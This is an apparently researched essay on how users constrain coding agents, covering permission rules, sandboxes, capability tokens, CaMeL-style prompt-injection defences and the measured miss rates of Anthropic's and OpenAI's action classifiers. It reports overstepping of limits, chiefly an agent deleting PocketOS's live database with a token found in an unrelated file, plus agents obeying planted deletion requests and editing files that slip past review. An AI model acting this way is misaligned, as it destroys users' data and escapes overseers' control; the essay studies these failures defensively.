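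The sandbox separately protects settings files by blocking all sandboxed commands from writing to them. The only way to lift this block is to turn off all of the sandbox's file restrictions. Codex's default sandbox makes the project's `.codex` and `.git` folders, and everything inside them, read-only.

A user can lose this protection in Claude Code in two ways. When the agent asks to change a file in `.claude`, the prompt includes an option to let it edit its own settings for the rest of the session, so one hurried choice can remove the protection. In bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code allows changes to protected files without asking. Deny rules still apply in that mode, but an agent could edit the file that contains them. An organisation can reduce the risk by putting important bans in managed settings. An individual can turn on the sandbox and add a deny rule against editing the settings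 file.

### Keeping the rules in order

Besides missing what its author didn't foresee, a rule can contain mistakes. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the surveyed papers assumes an honest policy author and leaves errors in the policy itself unaddressed. Some mistakes in Claude Code settings have no visible effect until the agent breaks the ban:

- A rule that forbids the Write tool to touch a certain path never matches, because Claude Code checks file paths only against Edit and Read rules.
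- A path that begins with a single slash doesn't start from the top of the disk. In a user's personal settings, a ban on reading `/secrets` protects a folder inside `~/.claude` and leaves the project's own `secrets` folder open.
- A file called `.claudeignore` has no effect at all, although its name suggests that it hides files from the agent.

Claude Code warns at startup about a deny or ask rule that names an unknown tool, but the slash example contains no error that software could recognise. A user can test an important rule by asking the agent to try a harmless version of the forbidden action, such as reading a dummy file in the protected folder.

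Even a correct rule determines only whether a kind of action is permitted. Rashidi points out that this is different from whether the user wants the action now. An allow rule for commits lets the agent commit half-finished work, and a deny rule for pushes blocks a push the programmer has just requested.

Rules and sandboxes can also block too much. Docker, a tool for running software in containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. The test runner Jest can hang there, and Git fails when it has to replace a protected file. Users can exempt a program, but it then runs with the user's full access, and a broad exemption for Docker covers everything Docker can do. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox first, for instance by adding one writable folder, instead of teaching the reviewing model to approve those actions.

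New versions can change what happens when no rule applies. Before version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, auto mode blocked any direct push to a repository's default branch, which usually holds the main copy of the code. The following versions allowed routine pushes to it. Since version 2.1.211, auto mode has by default allowed pushes to any branch of the working repository except those whose names suggest they are used for publishing or deployment. Updating therefore removed a safeguard for programmers who had not written a deny or ask rule covering these pushes.

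Anthropic originally described auto mode as ending an unattended run after repeated blocks. According to its current documentation, the agent instead keeps working without the blocked action.

Users also loosen their own settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June 2026:

- 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
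- 62 percent of users had used bypassPermissions mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

Many of the handwritten rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent covered programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code, which is almost as broad. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote an allow rule gave the agent close to unrestricted shell access.

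Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with a classifier, so it had a reason to stress how little protection the prompts gave. The 62 percent also includes both people who once silenced a prompt for running tests and people who bypass every check. None of the figures shows how many users have written deny rules.

Whether a user's veto still holds under looser settings depends on where the user put it. In bypassPermissions mode, a programmer's deny rule on pushing still applies, but a programmer who was relying on Claude Code's ordinary prompts no longer gets them. Auto mode restores some protection by ignoring allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. It leaves the settings file unchanged, so those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode that uses them.

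## Withholding the power to do the forbidden thing

A user can withhold the access an agent needs for a forbidden action, for example by giving it a login key that doesn't work for that action. A permission rule, by contrast, blocks something the agent could otherwise do. Without the access, the agent can still try any command or script, but the server or operating system refuses the action. Computer scientists have studied this approach, called capability-based security, since the 1960s.

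### Where capabilities come from

In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1965) wanted many people to share one computer without damaging each other's work. They gave each running computation a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of stored data, and records what the computation may do with it, such as only read it or also write to it. A computation refers to data by the position of its capability in this list, so it can't even name data for which it has no capability.

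A computation could also start another one with an empty list and pass on some of its own capabilities, but no others. An agent that delegates to sub-agents could follow the same rule. A confused instruction might then give a sub-agent the wrong job, but it couldn't give the sub-agent powers that the main agent lacked.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. Its design principles include least privilege, which gives every program only the rights its job requires. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error, which also applies to an overeager agent. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until someone grants it. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up,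 recovery and maintenance.

### Bans compared with grants

Most vetoes are bans, which leave the agent free to do anything the user didn't think to forbid. If the user grants permissions instead, the agent can do only what those permissions allow.

In a hypothetical example, a hosting service offers 200 operations, 30 of them destructive, and a task needs 6 harmless ones. A user who tries to ban the destructive operations but remembers only 27 leaves 3 available to the agent. A user who grants only the 6 blocks the other 194 without having to know what they do. If the service adds 10 operations next month, the agent can use all of them under the bans but none under the grant.

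Mistakes are also easier to catch in a system that grants permissions than in one that bans actions. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that an error in granting tends to refuse access, which users soon notice, whereas an error in banning tends to allow access, which can go unnoticed in normal use. With an agent, a missing grant interrupts a task on the first day, but a missing ban may stay hidden until the agent deletes something.

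### A key that can't push

Git makes it easy to withhold the power to push. A commit records changes on the programmer's own machine, so only a push needs the server's permission. An agent can therefore do nearly all of its work with a read-only key, like the deploy keys that GitHub issues by default.

1. The programmer gives the agent a separate working copy of the code and a read-only key as its only credential for the server.
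2. The agent downloads the code, fixes the bug, runs the tests and commits the result.
3. If the agent tries to push, the server sees that the key has no write access and rejects the push. The wording of the command makes no difference, and neither does hiding it in a script.
4. The programmer reviews the commits and pushes them with a different key, which the agent can't read.

This arrangement works better than a deny rule for a "no" that lasts "until I review", because nobody has to change a setting afterwards. The programmer completes the job by doing the push, and the agent's key stays the same for the next one.

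The guarantee depends on the agent having no other way to push code. A programmer's ordinary key is often stored on the same computer, and an agent that can read it can use it to push. The read-only key also protects only one server, so an agent with an email tool could still send the unreviewed code to a colleague.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of PocketOS's live database to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

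The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch, which it decided to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software send commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. A single command then took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored in the same volume. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

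The agent had been given written rules. In its explanation afterwards, it quoted one against guessing and another against destructive or irreversible Git commands that the user had not requested. Crane considers these consistent with Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules. The second rule mentions only Git, so its wording does not cover deleting a storage volume, although its purpose does. Hossain and Mahmud's prompts had the same weakness. The agent confessed to breaking the rule, but its confession, like the Replit agent's, is weak evidence of the cause.

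PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts part of this. It lists tokens limited to a workspace or a project, and project tokens can be narrowed to one environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

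The table compares what different grants would probably have done.

| What the agent could have found | Would it have allowed the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Account token, as in the incident | Yes |
| Project token limited to production | Yes |
| Project token limited to staging | No, provided that Railway kept the two environments' volumes apart |
| Token for domain changes only | No |
| No token at all | No |

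The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes might therefore not have saved the database. Someone who manages the domains of a live service needs a token that works in production, and a production token limited only by environment could still delete the production volume. A token limited to domain changes would have prevented the loss, but Railway lists no such token for ordinary scripts and mentions granular permissions only for third-party applications that act on a user's behalf. The safest option at the time was to give the agent a staging token and keep all other tokens where it couldn't read them.

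Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its API so that users can undo any deletion within 48 hours, as they already could on its website. This is another way to narrow a right, because the same token now permits only deletions the user can reverse. The change also protects customers who choose the wrong kind of token.

### The confused deputy

Limiting an agent's permissions helps less when the task requires a dangerous one. An agent that answers email must be able to send it, and a stranger could email the agent instructions to misuse that permission.

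*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file for debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing data was lost.

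The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and couldn't indicate which it was using. Tymshare's engineers tried adding exceptions to the rules for opening files, until the conditions needed fourteen logical operators. In Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A capability both names a file and authorises its use, so a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it.

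An agent is in a similar position when it reads an email with a planted instruction to forward the user's documents. The agent has the right to forward them, even though the sender doesn't. The agent's position is arguably worse than the compiler's, because the model receives the user's request and the email in one stream of text and can confuse the two.

### How CaMeL separates the user from everyone else

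In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, a system that keeps the two apart in software. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023 and explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose a tenant writes, "Send my signed lease to the address in the agency's last email." CaMeL would turn this into a short program, roughly as follows.

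```python
message = latest_email(sender="agency")
address = quarantined_model("Which address should get the lease?",
                            message, EmailAddress)
lease = open_file("signed_lease.pdf")
send(to=address, attachment=lease)
```

1. **Plan.** A privileged model reads the tenant's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the email, so a planted instruction can't add a step.
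2. **Extraction.** An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the program, fetches the email. A second model, the quarantined one, reads it and returns an email address. This model has no tools, so a planted instruction can at most make it return the wrong address.
3. **Labels.** The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Because the address came from the email, it inherits the email's untrusted label.
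4. **Policy check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the proposed call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny" and a reason. The policy might allow the lease to go only to a trusted address and have the system ask the tenant about any other.

The last two steps fix a gap in Willison's original design, which kept an attacker from changing the plan but not the address. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they describe data. A capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense gives a program the right to use an object.

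This gives some vetoes strong protection against outsiders. If the privileged model writes a plan without a push, nothing in a web page or file can add one. A policy could also block any email to the landlord, whatever the plan contains.

CaMeL protects less well against overeagerness because it trusts the user and the privileged model. If that model decides on its own that a push would help, the push becomes part of the plan, and only a policy that forbids the push will stop it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that models can misread a user's intentions or make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy.

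### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks. It plants attackers' instructions in the data the agent reads, then measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, describes CaMeL as much more secure on AgentDojo than filtering tools or adding warnings to the prompt, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. According to the paper, this drop should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

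*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL, when run with GPT-4o, used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task. CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a newer system for authorising tool calls, attributes this to long programs, repeated attempts after errors and extra calls to the quarantined model.

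Weak models lose much more. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran several defences on 15 open models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters. We can infer little from these figures about CaMeL with a frontier model, but they are relevant to people who run agents on their own computers.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks in 13,935 runs | Tokens per run |
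|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent, mainly because small models often couldn't write a working program. With 8 of the 15 models, the final program failed to run in more than 15 percent of cases, and with one model it failed in 68 percent. Within the Gemma 4 family, the share of cases without a working program fell from 22.9 percent for the smallest model to 3.3 percent for the largest.

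### What came after CaMeL

*Progent* (2025) applies least privilege to individual tool calls. A policy lists which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, and software checks each call against it. People can write these policies, or a model can write one for each request and update it during the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that handwritten policies are prone to errors and that planted text in a tool result could lead the model to loosen its own restrictions.

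Xu and colleagues found that the policies their open models wrote let attacks through on 14 of the 15. The contrast with CaMeL resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about defaults. An attack may succeed if a model makes a mistake about which calls to allow, whereas a mistake that keeps a program from running loses the user the task.

In CapLite, their own system, the model doesn't write the policy and must commit to every action that changes something before it reads any outside data. Ordinary code then checks that the user's request contains each recipient, amount and object. If the user has only described a recipient ("my landlord"), the system must ask the user. No attack succeeded, but CapLite's task completion rate under attack was 21 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

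FIDES, a Microsoft system from Costa and colleagues, tracks both how trustworthy data is and who may see it. In a simple agent, reading one untrusted email makes everything in the context window suspect, and a strict policy must then block every consequential action. FIDES stores the email in a variable that the planning model can pass along without reading. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. It also completed 8 percent more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic planner subject to the same kind of checks. With the policy checks turned off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 percent.

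Labels can enforce vetoes that no login key can express, such as "don't let my employer see my medical letters". In FIDES, a label can list the people allowed to read a document, and data drawn from two documents can be read only by people on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read one letter and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a rule that lets the agent send the summary only if every recipient is on the summary's list. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this kind of restriction in 1975 as "putting strings on information", with the example of a tax adviser who must not pass on a client's income. At the time, computer systems that could do this were rare and incomplete.

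CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, which makes vetoes about order awkward. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before any of it runs. They convert the program into a map of all the paths it could take and test the map against formulas. "Don't push until I review" might become:

**AG(push ⇒ reviewed)**

Here AG means "at every point on every path", so the formula fails if any path reaches a push without a review. The checker returns the offending path, which the model can use to repair the plan. This saves the agent from doing hours of work before being refused at the last step. But the formula shows only that the plan includes a review, not that the programmer will actually look at the code. The method also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

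### An allowed action may still be unwanted

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how well a capability can protect files from a misled agent. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in a sandbox with real folders. A reference monitor, which is software outside the model, checked every attempted deletion and allowed it only with a token for that folder. The model never saw the token.

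No file outside a token's scope was deleted in 1,350 trials. Models took part in only 600 of these, because the other 750 involved forged, altered, expired or unsigned messages that the software rejected before any model read them. In the 600 trials, the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the monitor blocked them all. Of these attempts, 34 used a link that appeared to be inside the folder but led out of it, and a check that only compared the text of the path would have allowed all 34. Leong describes the trials as a test of whether the software works correctly, which is a weaker claim than resistance to a determined attacker.

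The monitor offered no protection inside the permitted folder. In 42 trials, a properly signed message contained a planted request to delete files that the token covered. The agent deleted at least one file in 31 of those trials (74 percent). When the owner had approved a deletion, the agent carried it out in 120 of 150 trials (80 percent). The monitor could not distinguish the two cases because the agent held a valid token for the right folder in both.

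Tokens with narrower permissions would limit the harm. A token for one file would have exposed only that file, but the owner would then have to issue a new token for each deletion, which is close to approving each one by hand.

Leong's October 2026 revision also corrected several earlier claims. The first version presented a keyword score as evidence that models detect forged authority, but the score mostly matched negated phrases. It gave 1.21 percent as the average rate at which models attempted a forbidden deletion, whereas other ways of scoring the same trials give 12.9 or 20.2 percent. It also wrongly said that AI companies had received advance notice and that the code was public. The sandbox result doesn't depend on these claims, but nobody else has replicated it, and the revision came without code or data.

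### Coarse rights and the work of dividing them

A user can withhold only the rights that a service treats as separate. Railway's tokens distinguished between environments but not between changing a domain and deleting a database. Even Dennis and Van Horn's read and write permissions would be too coarse to enforce "edit my notes but don't delete them", because a program that can write to a file can also replace its contents with a blank page. Undo periods and separate backups would protect against this better than narrower permissions.

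The restriction must cover every tool that could do the forbidden thing. In Leong's sandbox, Gemini made three calls to a code-execution tool that the monitor didn't supervise. The sandbox didn't execute them, but a real system might have.

Dividing rights takes work. A hypothetical small company with six online services, each with a test version and a live version, and three kinds of agent task would need 36 tokens to have one for each combination. It would have to create, store, renew and eventually cancel them all. Few small companies would do this when a single token that opens everything is easier. CaMeL replaces some of this work with policies that someone must write and maintain. Willison is enthusiastic about the system but doubts that ordinary users can manage the policies, because he struggled with Amazon's permission settings even after two decades of work on application security.

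Hardy's team had a better experience building an operating system based on capabilities. They had feared that capabilities would fill the computer's storage, but the result was usually smaller than its conventional equivalents because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. Hardy also warns that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Today's agents mostly work with services that nobody designed around capabilities, so their users are closer to that situation.

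Some vetoes don't match any permission that could be withheld. "Fix the bug, but don't rewrite my code" forbids a manner of working, but the fix and the rewrite both need permission to change the same file. "Use my card for groceries, not gifts" forbids a purpose, but the same shop may sell both. Free text poses the same problem. CapLite fixes who receives a message but leaves its wording to the model. If a tenant lets an agent email the landlord but forbids rudeness, the agent needs the same permission to send a polite email as an insulting one, so a person or a program has to read the draft.

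## Asking the user, or a model that answers for the user

With an approval prompt, the harness pauses before a tool call, shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer. The user knows things that no rule or login key can express, such as whether an email to the landlord sounds rude or whether the promised review has taken place. But a prompt upholds a veto only if the user reads it, and people read less carefully the more prompts they get. Several companies have therefore begun using a permission classifier to decide instead.

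### Why people stop reading prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97 percent. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3 percent of individual actions. Part of that gap is unrelated to attention, since users often reject a plan just to ask for changes. But users may also pay more attention to plans, because a plan comes once per task and describes the work in ordinary language, while permission prompts can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, each showing a line of code.

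To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

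| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught 89.6 percent, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, which suggests that people are unlikely to catch what the classifier misses.

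Testers tired during the sessions. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The study's testers were working on someone else's code in an environment built for the study, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own database is at risk. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. These "clearly dangerous" commands are the kind the classifier's rules describe, but many vetoes forbid something that looks ordinary, such as a push. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the classifier the default. Willison accepts that the classifier beats constant prompting, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands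 still got through and wants more independent confirmation.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and because users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have given the agent safer work.

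Requiring an agent to ask first is more practical when the requirement covers only a few actions. An ask rule for pushes might produce three prompts a day, few enough for a programmer to read properly. According to Anthropic, an ordinary Claude Code prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which ends routine prompting for the rest of the session, but a prompt from the user's own ask rule doesn't have that option.

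### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up my branches", and the agent asks to run a command that deletes branches on the shared server. Auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, handles that command as follows.

1. The harness applies the user's permission rules, which can settle the matter before any model is involved.
2. The harness exempts some calls from review. Tools that only read or search run at once. So do edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control.
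3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents. In a fast first stage, the classifier answers with a single token, to block or to allow. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the call, the classifier reads the same text again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls never get this far, which keeps the cost down.
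5. The harness runs the command or returns a refusal, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated refusals, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The branch deletion should fail at the fourth step. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own arguments for its actions, and also removes tool results because planted instructions arrive in them. If a web page tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier reads the agent's tool call but not the page. The call would send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block it.

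Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Without tool results, the classifier can't tell whether an agent cancelling job "abc123" got that ID from a list of the user's own jobs or guessed it. Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier selected facts, such as whether a push is going to a public repository and whether a Git command might discard uncommitted work.

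The agent itself reads every web page and file, so a separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds any. The classifier also reviews each task the agent hands to a sub-agent, because an unauthorised task would look authorised once the sub-agent starts. Another check when the sub-agent finishes can only add a warning to its results.

### Hard and soft denials

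The classifier's rules are sentences in ordinary English. Anthropic divides the prohibitions into hard and soft denials.

A hard denial applies whatever the user writes in the conversation. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets outside the trusted environment, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as a force-push. An exception in the settings overrides them, as does a message that specifically asks for the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not.

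Users can add their own sentences to either list. "Never contact my landlord by any channel" would be a reasonable hard denial, and could cover email, text messages, web forms and the landlord's second address. But a model still has to interpret it, so Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule for actions that must never run. In a company, a developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft denials but not its hard ones.

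A boundary stated only in chat is easier to undo. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences that limit what agents can do, tested auto mode by making Claude propose particular tool calls. When the user's own input contained the instruction to make a call, auto mode allowed every call. This is largely by design, because Anthropic intends explicit requests to count as consent. It also means that a programmer who writes "don't push until I review" and later pastes in a checklist ending with "push to main" may lift the ban by accident.

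### Error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block 850. The second stage reverses 810 of those blocks and leaves 40, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

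Whether 40 mistaken blocks is a lot depends on how many blocks are correct. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent also attempts 10 overeager actions during those 10,000 calls. The classifier would stop about 8 of them and miss about 2, so about 40 of the 48 blocks would be mistakes. A user who reviews mostly false alarms may start approving actions without checking them, much as people do with ordinary permission prompts. This is one reason Anthropic has the agent look for another way to continue instead of stopping for the user each time.

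The 17 percent figure rests on 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from mistaking something the user said for consent. Anthropic now specifies in some rules what a user's message must contain. For example, the rule on destructive Git commands requires the user to have named both the operation and its target, which is easier to check than whether the user would have agreed.

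Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off every check, but arguably a step backwards for those who read each prompt carefully. It advises against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Tests that Anthropic commissioned

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic says it used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment. Apollo then tested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

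Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than fix the examples it was given. But these attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7 percent doesn't estimate how often the classifier misses a well-meaning agent that oversteps.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. The test provides little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost as well without it. In bypassPermissions mode, their average attack success rate was 0.09 percent, or about 2 in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720.

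### What independent tests found

Researchers outside Anthropic have reported much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a stress test called AmPermBench. In each of its 128 requests, a user asks an agent to tidy up code branches, computing jobs, online services or stored files, with forbidden items right next to permitted ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers that also includes a colleague's job.

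Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected at least one forbidden item. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81 percent. The total combines two separate problems:

- In 51 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project, which auto mode exempts from review. Often it couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, so it edited the file that listed the objects.
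- In the other 64 cases, the classifier reviewed the action and approved it. It missed 70.3 percent of the forbidden actions that reached it and blocked 31.9 percent of the permitted ones.

The agent used the most convenient tool, and Ji and colleagues stress that it wasn't trying to evade the classifier. The exemption is based on the assumption that edits in the project are harmless. That assumption fails when a project file, such as a configuration that a deployment system reads, controls something outside the project.

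They also warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17 percent, which comes from ordinary work. Auto mode made little difference to the final results. The agent completed 32.8 percent of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 percent with no checks.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 requests to test newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54 percent), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93 percent) and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80 percent). There was no significant evidence that any of the three checkers could tell forbidden actions from permitted ones.

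Missing information was the main reason. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result contained the rule the action broke. For instance, the benchmark's answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, although the user had never said whose files to delete. A careful person given only the checker's information might have approved many of these actions too.

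Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. They then resubmitted the recorded actions to the same checkers.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
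| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell sharply. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no forbidden action in 384 runs, so the sentence helped the agents as well as the checkers.

When a user has stated a veto, the situation is closer to the tests with stated limits, so miss rates of 8 to 26 percent are a better guide than 54 to 93 percent. Even these rates may be optimistic, because the sentences added to state the limits came from the answer key, and a real user's veto is rarely so complete.

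The checkers were also inconsistent. When Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them, so it may approve an action that it blocked before.

Using a more capable model as the checker did not reliably help. In Codex and Qwen Code, it approved just as many forbidden actions. In Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, approvals of forbidden actions fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model declined to give a verdict at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. In another set of tasks, the number of legitimate actions mistakenly blocked rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

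The experiment is also relevant to Anthropic's decision to hide tool results. In the same test run on several models, adding tool results to the original requests raised the miss rate from 58 to 62 percent. When the requests stated the limits, adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9 to 2 percent. The rate fell most for job cancellations, from 60 to 4 percent. In those cases, the command contains only a number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result.

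A checker can't easily enforce a ban on touching a colleague's jobs if it can't find out whose jobs they are. But hiding tool results is meant to protect the checker from hostile text, and Yang and colleagues did not plant any in what their checkers read. Giving the checker a few verified facts, such as who owns each job, might provide most of the benefit of showing it tool results, with less exposure to hostile text.

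### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex runs the agent in a sandbox and consults a reviewer only when an action would go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer method, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

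The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. According to OpenAI, it reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, such as finding out what a command would affect. It therefore has more evidence than Anthropic's classifier, but it reads text that an attacker could have written.

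Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections in three categories. It approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had approved. For that last figure, they count the user's approval as the right answer, although they also argue that people approve commands without understanding them. In some of the remaining 0.9 percent, the reviewer may have caught a request that a tired user should have refused.

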